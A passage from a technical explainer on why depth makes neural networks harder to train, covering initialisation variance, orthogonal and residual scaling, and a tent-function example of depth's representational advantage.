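Depth also causes problems at moderate widths. A common scheme, Kaiming initialisation, draws Gaussian weights with variance 2/d. This keeps the average squared length of a layer's output constant from layer to layer, but a few draws with unusually large outputs dominate that average. For a ReLU network without biases, the logarithm of the length falls by about 5/(4d) per layer on average, and its variance grows by about the same amount.

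The values in *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026), which studies deep leaky ReLU networks, match this estimate. The natural logarithm of the signal's length falls per layer by 0.0214 at width 60, 0.0127 at width 100 and 0.0031 at width 400. At width 100, a typical signal keeps 28% of its length after 100 layers and about three millionths after 1,000. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 0.1414 to 0.1432 removes this drift but not the random variation, which after 1,000 layers still typically multiplies or divides the length by about 30. Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths before the ReLU acts, reduce the drift at width 100 to 0.0077.

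The projected loss J does not depend on the scale of the weights, so a deep, narrow network can have a very low J at its initial weights even though its gradients are too small to train it.

*Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) compares three kinds of initial weights in plain and residual ReLU networks of various depths, with five runs each. In both architectures, networks trained reliably across depths only when they started from orthogonal matrices with a particular structure, and not from Kaiming weights or independent random orthogonal matrices. Skip connections therefore did not remove the need for suitable initial weights. The comparison uses test accuracy, so we cannot tell from it whether the failed runs were stuck or slow.

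Residual blocks need their own scaling. If each of 50 blocks adds a random contribution as long as its input and perpendicular to it, the squared length of the signal doubles at every block and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Dividing each contribution by the square root of the number of blocks keeps the growth below a factor of e ≈ 2.72. *On residual network depth* (2025) reports that a recent analysis of deep linear networks found the same scaling. Normalisation layers are the usual remedy, but the paper also describes two methods, Fixup and SkipInit, that train deep residual networks without normalisation by rescaling weights or blocks at the start of training.

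### Which benefits belong to depth?

Much of depth's effect on the loss at critical points comes from the number of parameters. With ten inputs and one output, a network with three hidden layers of 50 units has 5,550 weights and up to 5,400 independent tangent features. A network with one hidden layer of 540 units has 5,940 weights and the same maximum. If both reached that maximum, they would have the same J on noise targets.

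One benefit of depth itself, as Kawaguchi and Bengio note, is that deep networks can represent certain functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones. For example, the tent function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes ten hidden layers of two units each and gives a function with 1,024 straight pieces on this interval. That function fits 1,025 evenly spaced points whose targets alternate between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 512 units to fit them, because each unit adds at most one bend and no straight piece can pass through three of the points.

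This benefit reduces the lowest loss the network can reach, but the loss at the poor minima stays the same. By the theorem of Christof and Kowalczyk, the ten-layer network of width 2 also has local minima that reproduce the best linear fit. On these data points, the best line is flat and has a loss of about 128, while the network's lowest possible loss is 0. The lowest possible loss for a shallow network of width 2 is far above 0, so depth widens the gap between this minimum and the best the network can achieve.

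Whether training can use the larger function class of a deeper network depends on normalisation, skip connections and initial weights. Batch normalisation did not fix training in the 56-layer plain network, and skip connections did not fix it in residual networks with Kaiming weights in the 2025 experiments. Well-chosen orthogonal weights made plain networks trainable without skip connections. Training a wider network depends less on these choices. At a suitable initial scale, extra width makes dead layers rarer and reduces the random variation in signal length, whereas each extra layer makes dead layers more likely and increases the variation.
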